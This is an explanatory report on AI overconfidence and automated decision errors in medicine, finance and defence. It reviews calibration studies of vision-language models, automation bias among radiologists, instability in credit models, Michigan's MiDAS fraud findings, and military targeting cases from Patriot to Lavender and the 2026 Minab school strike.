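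### Eight open models, all too confident

Easier questions also reveal overconfidence. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight general-purpose vision-language models with downloadable weights. The questions came from three collections and asked, for example, which organ a scan shows or whether it contains an abnormality. For the main results, they measured confidence by agreement over 20 runs:

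| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 | 0.605 | 0.943 | 0.338 |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 | 0.651 | 0.954 | 0.304 |
| InternVL3 | 2 | 0.554 | 0.774 | 0.220 |
| InternVL3 | 8 | 0.618 | 0.811 | 0.192 |
| InternVL3 | 38 | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.218 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7 | 0.434 | 0.640 | 0.206 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 34 | 0.472 | 0.751 | 0.279 |

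Every model was overconfident by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were no less overconfident. The largest Qwen model was 9 points more accurate than the smallest, but its confidence was higher by about as much. The models were more overconfident on open questions than on those with a fixed choice of answers, such as yes or no.

Asking models to reason step by step made little difference, and most ways of asking them to state their confidence were no better than the simplest one. The exception was asking for several candidate answers, each with its own confidence, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from 0.419 to 0.356 on open questions.

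Platt scaling, a correction applied after the model has answered, did far better. It fits two numbers, a and b, on questions with known answers:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × confidence + b)))

The correction reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on the other questions. Byun and colleagues fitted and tested it on different questions from the same collections, so these figures don't show how well it would work on another hospital's scans.

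Platt scaling also doesn't help a doctor choose which answers to check, because it leaves their ranking by confidence unchanged. On the questions with fixed choices, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was only between 0.55 and 0.66 for the three mid-sized models. When the ranking is this weak, an accurate correction has to give most answers a confidence near the model's average accuracy. To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added a signal of whether the answer was grounded in the image. Such a signal can come from altering the image and measuring how the model's output changes. Across all eight models, the signal raised AUROC by 5.3 percentage points on average, with larger gains on open-ended questions.

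*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* compares nine systems and finds that three of them do not use the X-ray and report high confidence on wrong answers. A model that received only text came within 5.7 percentage points of the most accurate system, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

### "No" to every collapsed lung

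A model can also have good average accuracy but fail completely on one condition. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test on 864 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax on the image, so the labels were less doubtful than those taken from written reports.

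Three models, HuatuoGPT, Qwen and MedVLM-R1, found none of the 432 cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), not even among the 144 largest. Their balanced accuracy was exactly 50%, which means they answered "no" for all 864 images. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays showed a pneumothorax, a model that always answered "no" would be 98% accurate.

These models rejected pneumothorax more firmly than any other finding, with scores far from the cut-off. Moving the cut-off would not fix this, at least for Qwen, because ranking all the images by how strongly it favored "yes" gave an AUROC of only 0.586. The cut-off was the main problem for Claude Fable 5 in the portrait test, but not here.

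MedGemma, a medical model from Google, detected 38% of collapsed lungs. Its accuracy across all the images was 66.3%, but its confidence averaged 99.2%. Half of the images showed a collapsed lung, so it must have been right on about 95% of the images without one, and nearly all of its mistakes were misses. Lingshu, another medical model, was right on 76.7% of the images with an average confidence of 84.1%. Not all medical models are as overconfident as MedGemma, but a hospital would need to test each condition separately to find this fault.

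### Taking away the right answer

A multiple-choice exam normally guarantees that one of the listed diagnoses is right. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed that guarantee. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical exam for language models, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked the changed questions and confirmed the new option as correct in 68 of them. These are the numbers of right answers out of 68, from the study's table:

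| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Fewer right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 55 | 29 | 26 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions would do equally well on both versions, since the medicine hasn't changed. They take the drop as a sign that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns.

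The models may have done worse on the changed questions because those questions are harder. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to rule out every other option, whereas on the original questions it only has to recognise the best one. Doctors might do worse on the changed questions too, but the study had no human participants.

The models still chose listed diagnoses when they could answer "none of these." GPT-4o did so on more than half of the changed questions. The study did not record the models' confidence, so they could have only slightly preferred these wrong answers.

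The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. This seems to contradict Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions, but the tasks differ. "None of the other answers" is a correct answer that a model can reach by elimination, and it gets credit under ordinary grading, while "I don't know" normally gets none. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better on this test.

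### Skin conditions missing from training

A dedicated skin classifier usually has to choose one of the conditions it was trained to name. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system that could name 26 common skin conditions. Those made up about 80% of the cases in its dataset, and hundreds of rarer conditions made up the other 20%. A classifier that must choose among the 26 gets every rarer case wrong, so its overall accuracy can't exceed about 80%, even if it gets every common case right.

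The rare conditions are near out-of-distribution inputs, and some had only one example in the dataset, too few to train a separate class. Roy and colleagues used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, covering the 26 common conditions and 199 rare ones. They divided the rare conditions into separate groups for training, tuning and testing. The rare conditions in the test were therefore absent from the network's training data, much as jaguars were absent from the Big Five network's.

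Roy and colleagues' method gives the network a separate "abstain" class for each rare condition in the training group. A single abstain class would have to cover rashes, hair loss and nail diseases that may have little in common. During training, the network also learns the coarser distinction between common and rare. They report that this worked better than leading methods that also train on outliers, including outlier exposure. They also used a table of penalties for different mistakes to compare methods, because some rare conditions are much more dangerous than others if left untreated.

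The test may be harder than real use, as the researchers acknowledge, because the training data for a real system would include some of the rare conditions seen in a clinic. Even so, the problem is large, because about 200 of every 1,000 patients would have a condition outside the 26. If a detector missed 55% of them, as the softmax detector did with near inputs to CIFAR-100 networks, 110 patients would be wrongly labeled with a common condition. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar cases, the detector would also flag 40 of the 800 patients with common conditions. The miss rate for skin photographs could differ considerably from 55%, since it depends on the network and on how closely the rare conditions resemble the common ones.

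### When doctors see wrong advice

A classifier's mistake matters less if the doctor who sees it overrules it. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested whether doctors do this, using 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment as the clearest of its kind. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had in fact simulated.

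The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

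Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so an evaluation with only correct suggestions would have missed most of the difference between them.

Clinicians in other specialties have also followed wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but led them to accept its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

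An experiment with a real product found a smaller effect on specialists. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial software that marks suspected aneurysms and once without. On ten of the scans, the software had marked a normal blood vessel. With three readers in each group, there were 30 readings of those false marks per group. These are the numbers in which the reader was certain that no aneurysm was present:

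| Experience | Without AI | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false marks when they used the software, compared with 9 without it. The most experienced group's ratings showed no significant change. That is encouraging, but the group had only three readers, all specialists in this kind of image. The very experienced readers in the mammogram study had a different task, and the advice they saw was perhaps more convincing, since a specific rating is harder to dismiss than a mark on a loop of blood vessel.

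The software also had clear benefits. The residents found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it, and average reading time across the nine readers fell by about a quarter. But Kim and colleagues chose scans on which the software had marked something, so the experiment gives little evidence about aneurysms the software misses. Several readers trusted that its makers had tuned it to miss very few.

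False marks would be much more common relative to true ones in everyday use, because only about 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Two of the radiologists told the researchers that they would feel compelled to order a follow-up on a mark for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. A more experienced radiologist doesn't solve that problem, because the mark is already on record and someone may have to justify ignoring it.

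Wrong advice can also change a treatment plan even when the diagnosis stays right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents saw wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly under BI-RADS, they still chose the next step that matched the AI's error. The reverse, a wrong category with the right next step, happened in only 4.3%. Scoring only the residents' categories would have missed much of the harm to their decisions.

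It is less clear how much an AI's confidence adds to this deference. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured text makes doctors more likely to accept a wrong answer, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. The experiments therefore show that doctors often follow wrong advice, but not that they would follow it less if the system stated a lower confidence.

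### From a wrong answer to a harmed patient

The reader studies used simulated decisions or old scans, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers, but the results still give a rough idea of scale. Suppose an AI suggests the wrong rating for 5% of mammograms, and radiologists react as they did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. Very experienced radiologists would be 37 percentage points less accurate on those images than with correct advice, which adds about 18 wrong ratings per 1,000 mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists would make about 30 more wrong ratings per 1,000.

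These numbers count errors, not harmed patients. A second reader may catch the mistake, and an error may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, a late cancer diagnosis or nothing at all. The comparison is also with an AI that is always right rather than with no AI. In the aneurysm study, the software helped residents but also raised false alarms, so its overall effect on patients could be positive even if some come to harm.

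The closest result from medical practice concerns doctors' skills rather than overconfident answers. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. They found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. Missed growths can develop into cancer, but the study's figures measure detection, not how many patients later became ill. Because the study was observational, something other than the AI may also have contributed to the decline.

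Patients who send their own scans to a chatbot may have no doctor to overrule it. The Decoder and Datta et al. both describe sending scans to chatbots as increasingly common, and Datta et al. report that some patients favor the chatbot's reading over a doctor's. The reader studies measured how trained readers respond to advice, so they can't be used to estimate the risk to these patients.

To attribute an injury to a confident AI error, an investigator would need to know the model's output, what the doctor or patient saw of it, what they decided, and what happened afterwards. A missed pneumothorax is especially hard to trace because the patient may go to a different hospital when the symptoms get worse.

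## What has been measured in finance?

Measurements from finance show that many automatic yes-or-no decisions are fragile. These measurements are weaker evidence about overconfident neural networks, because most of the models were simpler than neural networks and few of the studies compared confidence with outcomes.

### Two accurate models, opposite answers

Suppose a bank trains two credit models on slightly different samples of past applications, and each is wrong about 180 of the same 1,000 test applicants. If both are wrong about the same 180 people, they always agree. If their mistakes don't overlap, they give opposite answers for 360 people. Both models are 82% accurate either way, so the bank can't tell from accuracy how many of its decisions depend on which model it happened to deploy.

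Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by retraining. They drew 101 new training sets at random from the original one, with some examples repeated and others left out, and trained a model on each. They then computed each person's self-consistency, the probability that two of these models, picked at random, give that person the same answer:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × (yes answers) × (no answers) / (101 × 100)

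It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50. A cut-off of 0.75 requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree.

One of their datasets has 244,107 mortgage applications from New York in 2017, and the models predicted whether the lender had approved each one. Another has 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, and the models predicted who would default. The ranges below run across white and non-white applicants in New York, and across women and men in Taiwan:

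| Data | Model | Error rate | People with self-consistency below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York mortgages | Logistic regression | 17–20% | 2% |
| New York mortgages | Random forest | 17–21% | 29–36% |
| New York mortgages | Decision tree | 20–23% | 41–47% |
| Taiwan credit cards | Logistic regression | 18–21% | 2–3% |
| Taiwan credit cards | Random forest | 21–23% | 24–28% |
| Taiwan credit cards | Decision tree | 27–29% | 57–60% |

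Logistic regression adds up weighted facts about the applicant and applies the sigmoid function. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest combines many trees. On the mortgage data, logistic regression and the forests had almost the same error rate, but the forests gave unstable answers for about a third of applicants, while logistic regression did so for almost none.

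Rejections were especially unstable. Among white applicants in New York, a typical single forest rejected 21%, but only about 6% were rejected by at least 87 of the 101 forests. With logistic regression, the two figures were 15% and 14%.

The likely reason is that random forests fit their training data more closely than logistic regression does, so their answers depend more on which examples are in it. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, random forests were right on around 95% of the training cases and logistic regression on just over 70%, although the forests did slightly worse on new cases. Nearly a quarter of people in that dataset had a self-consistency of about 0.5 with random forests, but this figure is for predicting crime rather than credit.

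When Cooper and colleagues replaced each of the 101 models with a vote among 21 forests, the share of New York applicants below 0.75 fell from 29–36% to 8–10%. They also tried withholding an answer from everyone below 0.75. With single forests, this cut the error rate on the remaining applicants to 6–7% but left about a third of applicants without a decision.

These results don't show that the models were overconfident. Self-consistency compares models with each other rather than with what happened, so 101 models can agree and all be wrong. It also counts only the final answers. A forest's probability of 0.51 for an applicant indicates a close call, but the cut-off turns it into a plain yes or no. In the mortgage data, an "error" is a disagreement with the lender's past decision, which may have been a mistake.

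The mortgage tests also included no neural networks, because training thousands of models on so much data took a lot of computation. A flexible network might behave more like the forests than like logistic regression, but these tests don't show whether it would.

### Noisier scores for thin credit files

Averaging many models can't supply information that a person's record lacks. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit reports for 50 million people to study this problem in VantageScore 3.0, a commercial US credit score. They asked how well the score at the time of a mortgage application predicted later default.

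Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether each applicant, accepted or not, fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards or car loans, within two years. Measured by AUROC, the score was 7% worse at predicting this for minority applicants than for others, and 9% worse for the lowest-income quarter than for everyone else. Income and minority status were both estimated, but the estimates matched borrowers' own reports fairly well where the two could be compared.

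The gap could exist because the scoring formula fits these groups badly or because their credit reports contain less useful information. To distinguish between these explanations, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from about 365,000 applicants' records, using logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees. Training a separate model for each group, or giving the smaller group more weight, barely narrowed the gap.

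Differences in the credit reports explained about half of the gap. Disadvantaged applicants more often had thin files (few loans or few years of history), past defaults, or only one type of loan. The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past defaults. Some lenders may not report missed payments, and some groups' defaults may be harder to predict.

A noisy credit score leads to overconfident predictions if a lender reads it the same way for everyone. Suppose 10% of a group will default, but their credit reports contain no useful information. The best estimate of each person's risk is then 10%, whatever their score. A lender who reads a high score as a 2% risk and a low one as a 30% risk is overconfident in both cases.

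VantageScore showed a milder version of this. Default rates changed less with the score in the groups for which it was noisier, and the same score corresponded to different default rates in different groups. The researchers' simulations show that noise can produce this pattern even when the score isn't biased against anyone. This comparison of scores with default rates is the closest thing to a calibration test in the two credit studies, though none of the models was a neural network.

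They also estimated what better information would be worth. In their model of a mortgage lender, making scores equally precise for all groups reduced the differences in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people it would have been efficient to lend to in the first place. This is a simulation, and it doesn't show how to get the missing information. One source is credit itself, which is harder to get for people with thin credit files.

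### What a 70% drop in false alerts leaves out

Banks also use models to flag payments that may involve money laundering. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) report in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* that one large UK bank cut its false alerts by 70% with such tools. They describe the method only as machine learning or data science, so it may not have been a neural network, and they give no confidence figures.

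The reduction sounds impressive, but it doesn't reveal what share of the remaining alerts is false. Two invented banks each start with 1,000 alerts, remove 70% of the false ones and keep all the true ones:

| | False alerts | True alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A, before | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Bank A, after | 285 | 50 | 85% |
| Bank B, before | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Bank B, after | 180 | 400 | 31% |

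Bank A is the more plausible case if laundering is rare, for the same reason that most leopard alarms were false when leopards were rare. The 70% figure is good news only if the bank still catches about as much laundering as before, because raising the threshold alone would also have cut false alerts.

Bholat and colleagues note that fewer false alerts mean fewer payments blocked or delayed by mistake, but they don't count the customers affected. The number of false alerts is a poor substitute for that count, because an analyst might clear one alert before the customer notices, while a different alert might delay someone's rent payment.

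To test a deep network for overconfidence here, a bank would have to compare the network's scores with the results of investigations, including investigations of a random sample of payments that raised no alert.

### When the pandemic changed the data

A model that starts out accurate can fail when customers' circumstances change. In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their machine-learning models, and about 35% reported worse performance. Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits* gives the sample as 32 banks, so 35% is about 11 banks if all of them answered the question.

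Bholat and colleagues think the likely causes were large economic changes such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which lets borrowers postpone payments. These changes could mislead a credit model through data drift, such as more applicants being out of work than in the training data, or through concept drift, where the same applicant now has a different chance of default. For example, a borrower who has lost a job might normally miss payments, but under forbearance the credit report might show no default.

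The second kind is harder to correct because the formula that adjusts for a changed base rate no longer applies if forbearance changes what defaulters look like in the data.

The survey is evidence that shift was a common problem, but it doesn't measure how bad the problem was. Banks could choose only between small and large effects, and their answers were opinions rather than measured error rates. The survey didn't separate neural networks from simpler models, and Bholat and colleagues point out that traditional models needed recalibrating too. It also had no question about whether confidence had stayed high while accuracy fell, as it did for the image networks that Ovadia and colleagues tested on corrupted pictures.

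The Bank of England's follow-up, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, recommends more continuous monitoring instead of one-off validation. Checking a loan model's accuracy is slow because a bank may wait months or years to learn whether a borrower defaults. The bank can detect changes in its applicants sooner, but those changes alone won't show whether the model's predictions are still right.

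Small banks relied more on outside suppliers during the pandemic. Bholat and colleagues warn that if many banks use the same supplier's model, they may all make the same mistake at once. The survey didn't measure how often this happened.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency provides one of the best-documented cases of automatic yes-or-no decisions about money. It used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS was not a neural network. Michigan Capitol Confidential, reporting on a later state audit, refers to "rules established in MiDAS".

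According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup from October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015, and some of the cases it decided dated back to 2007. An early review covered 22,427 of the 53,633 fraud findings from that period and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

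MIRS News Service gives the results of the state's final review, which covered 62,784 findings that people had not appealed:

| Who made the finding | Findings | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the system's error rate during this period at 93%, but that figure comes from the first batch alone. If the 40,195 findings in the final review include that batch, the state reversed about 74% of the others.

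These percentages are all shares of fraud findings. They don't measure the error rate over all benefit claims, most of which may have led to no finding, or how much real fraud MiDAS missed. Without confidence scores, they also can't show whether MiDAS was overconfident in the sense used for neural networks. A system that isn't overconfident in that sense can still do great damage if it automatically issues definite fraud findings and nobody checks the evidence first.

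The state still reversed 44% of the findings that involved an investigator, so adding one did not make the findings reliable. The rate may be lower because of the investigators' work, but they may also have received different kinds of cases. Some investigators may have deferred to the computer, as radiologists did when they saw a wrong rating.

The number of people affected is less certain than the number of findings. The Ford School says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the same number for everyone whose case was under review. The final review covered 49,910 people. If the reversals were spread evenly among them, about 35,000 had a finding reversed, not counting anyone who had already appealed.

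By August 2017 Michigan was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The Ford School reports a separate $20 million settlement in 2024, nearly nine years after the automatic fraud findings stopped.

Leaving cases undecided also held up payments. The later audit found that in December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but any honest claimants were still waiting for their money.

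## What has been measured in defence?

The best-known evidence from defence consists of accident inquiries, an Air Force general's remarks and press reports based on unnamed sources. It links wrong classifications to deaths, but only the general's remarks include a confidence figure that can be compared with accuracy. The most thoroughly investigated case, from 2003, didn't involve a neural network.

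### Two aircraft that looked like missiles

An American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in the early hours of 23 March 2003, as the jet descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Both of the Tornado's crew members died. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. The battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

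Patriot's computer compared each object's flight profile with programmed criteria. It also checked whether the object replied to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met them as it began its descent.

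The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure. The battery got no reply to its encrypted IFF signal, and it had no codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. A reply would have shown that the aircraft was friendly, but a missing reply could mean either a hostile aircraft or a friendly one with broken equipment.

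The Patriot crew could also have waited. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had received little training on false alarms. They also had a limited view of the surrounding airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

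The inquiry named all of these as contributing factors, along with the rules of engagement and the aircraft's route. US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

In April 2003, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. Agreement among three teams adds little evidence if they rely on similar displays and training, just as agreement between two copies of the same model adds little.

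### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance over the 30 days of the campaign. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot mistakenly shot at two aircraft, or about one in every 20,000 flights. But it engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, so the two aircraft made up 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18%, the same share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports.

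The low base rate has the same effect here as it did with the leopards. Suppose every real missile meets the criteria for firing, and so does one friendly flight in 1,000. With 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, four friendly aircraft meet the criteria for every missile that does, so an object that meets them has only a 20% chance of being a missile. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, the crew should hold fire unless they have other evidence. If letting a missile through is nine times as bad, they should fire, because 20% is above the cut-off of 10%. (The real odds for the Tornado are harder to estimate, because the board's ratio counts ballistic missiles rather than anti-radiation missiles.)

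The board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It considered this design necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. A psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s describes it in CNAS (2017) as one of the first US systems with what people now call "lethal autonomy". Even its semi-automatic mode was slightly more automated than its predecessor.

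Automation also had clear benefits. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The board therefore recommended keeping the system but giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended creating safe return corridors for aircraft and repairing the encrypted IFF mode, which had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

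Brookings uses the Tornado case to discuss errors from military AI. The case is good evidence about forced decisions, and the findings come from official inquiries. But it is not evidence that neural networks are overconfident, because the Patriot computer applied criteria that people had written, and the inquiries mention no confidence score.

### Right a quarter of the time

The closest thing to a calibration measurement is a test of an experimental target recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his account. The program performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a second sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead.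 Simpson said that the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

The 90% could be the program's average confidence. In that case, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.65, far larger than the typical gap for Ovadia and colleagues' ResNet on corrupted pictures. The 90% could also mean that the program was highly confident about 90 of every 100 answers. In that case, at least 65 of those 90 were wrong, because only about 25 of the 100 were right.

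On the first reading, sending uncertain cases to a person might not have helped much. If most answers had a confidence near 0.9, a rule that referred only answers below 0.8 would have let most of the mistakes through. Temperature scaling fitted on the oblique images would probably not have helped either, because the program worked well on those images and would have seemed to need little correction.

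Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that this kind of brittleness arises when the data contain too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead pictures but few from other angles, and they can't photograph another country's missiles as easily as makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians. Researchers therefore increasingly generate artificial training images from real ones, although Defense One gives no results for this approach.

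The test changed the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles together, so it is unclear which change caused the errors. Defense One doesn't report the number of images, the accuracy under the original conditions or the program's design, though a program that learns to recognise objects in images was probably a neural network. Simpson's account is a named official's summary rather than a published test. It fits the published results on distribution shift, but one experimental program from 2021 is weak evidence about the systems that armed forces use in 2026.

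### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's army was using an AI-based system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza as targets for assassination. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, the system scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The claims come from unnamed intelligence sources.

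According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), the army knew that the system made what it regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. One source said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. Ynetnews adds that the 10% figure came from an intelligence unit's check of a random sample of the system's predictions, and that the army approved extensive use because the unit found them 90% accurate.

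If these figures are right, the check would have caught few mistakes. Suppose the system flags 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 95 of those 100 are men. Checking that each person is male removes five errors and leaves 95. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 1,000 in less than six hours. Ynetnews describes a database of tens of thousands of people. A 10% error rate would mean thousands of them were wrongly listed, though the army would not necessarily have attacked everyone on the list.

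A 10% error rate among flagged people applies only to the population the unit sampled and the score cut-off it used. One intelligence officer described constant pressure to provide more targets. If commanders met that demand by accepting lower scores, the error rate would probably have risen. The figure also doesn't measure how many militants the system missed.

The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Some of the people Lavender flagged reportedly had only a loose connection to militant groups, and reviewers could disagree about whether such a person is a militant. Fortune's account also says the training data included civil defence workers. If they were labelled as militants, the system could have learned to give similar people high scores, and a reviewer using the same definition would have marked those scores as correct.

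Israel's army, the IDF, denied to the Guardian that it uses an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Even if those directives exist, officers could have ignored them. RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the army's systems.

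The claims about Lavender come from unnamed sources, and the army disputes them. The reported figures don't compare confidence with accuracy, but they describe a forced decision with a human check too brief to correct most errors.

### A school still listed as a military site

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The US military still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

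The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders.

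The wrong classification went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders choose targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Maven included Anthropic's Claude model, which suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts establishes that Claude or any other model classified the school as a military site.

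Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had traced the target coordinates to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials cited by the Los Angeles Times say that some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites unnamed sources, who blame people.

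The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who say that the Pentagon's target-development platform did warn staff to recheck outdated intelligence, and that staff ignored the warnings for the sake of speed. This may conflict with the Los Angeles Times' account, unless the warnings appeared in a different part of the process. The absence of a warning is reassuring only if the software checks for the problem, so if staff instead saw no warning and took the classification to be sound, they made the same kind of mistake as treating the Tornado's silence as a sign of hostility.

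Several articles, including Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, report that the Pentagon's investigators found an over-reliance on AI. These articles draw on one Bloomberg investigation, so they don't independently confirm the finding. The Pentagon has not published its findings. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials intend to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest.

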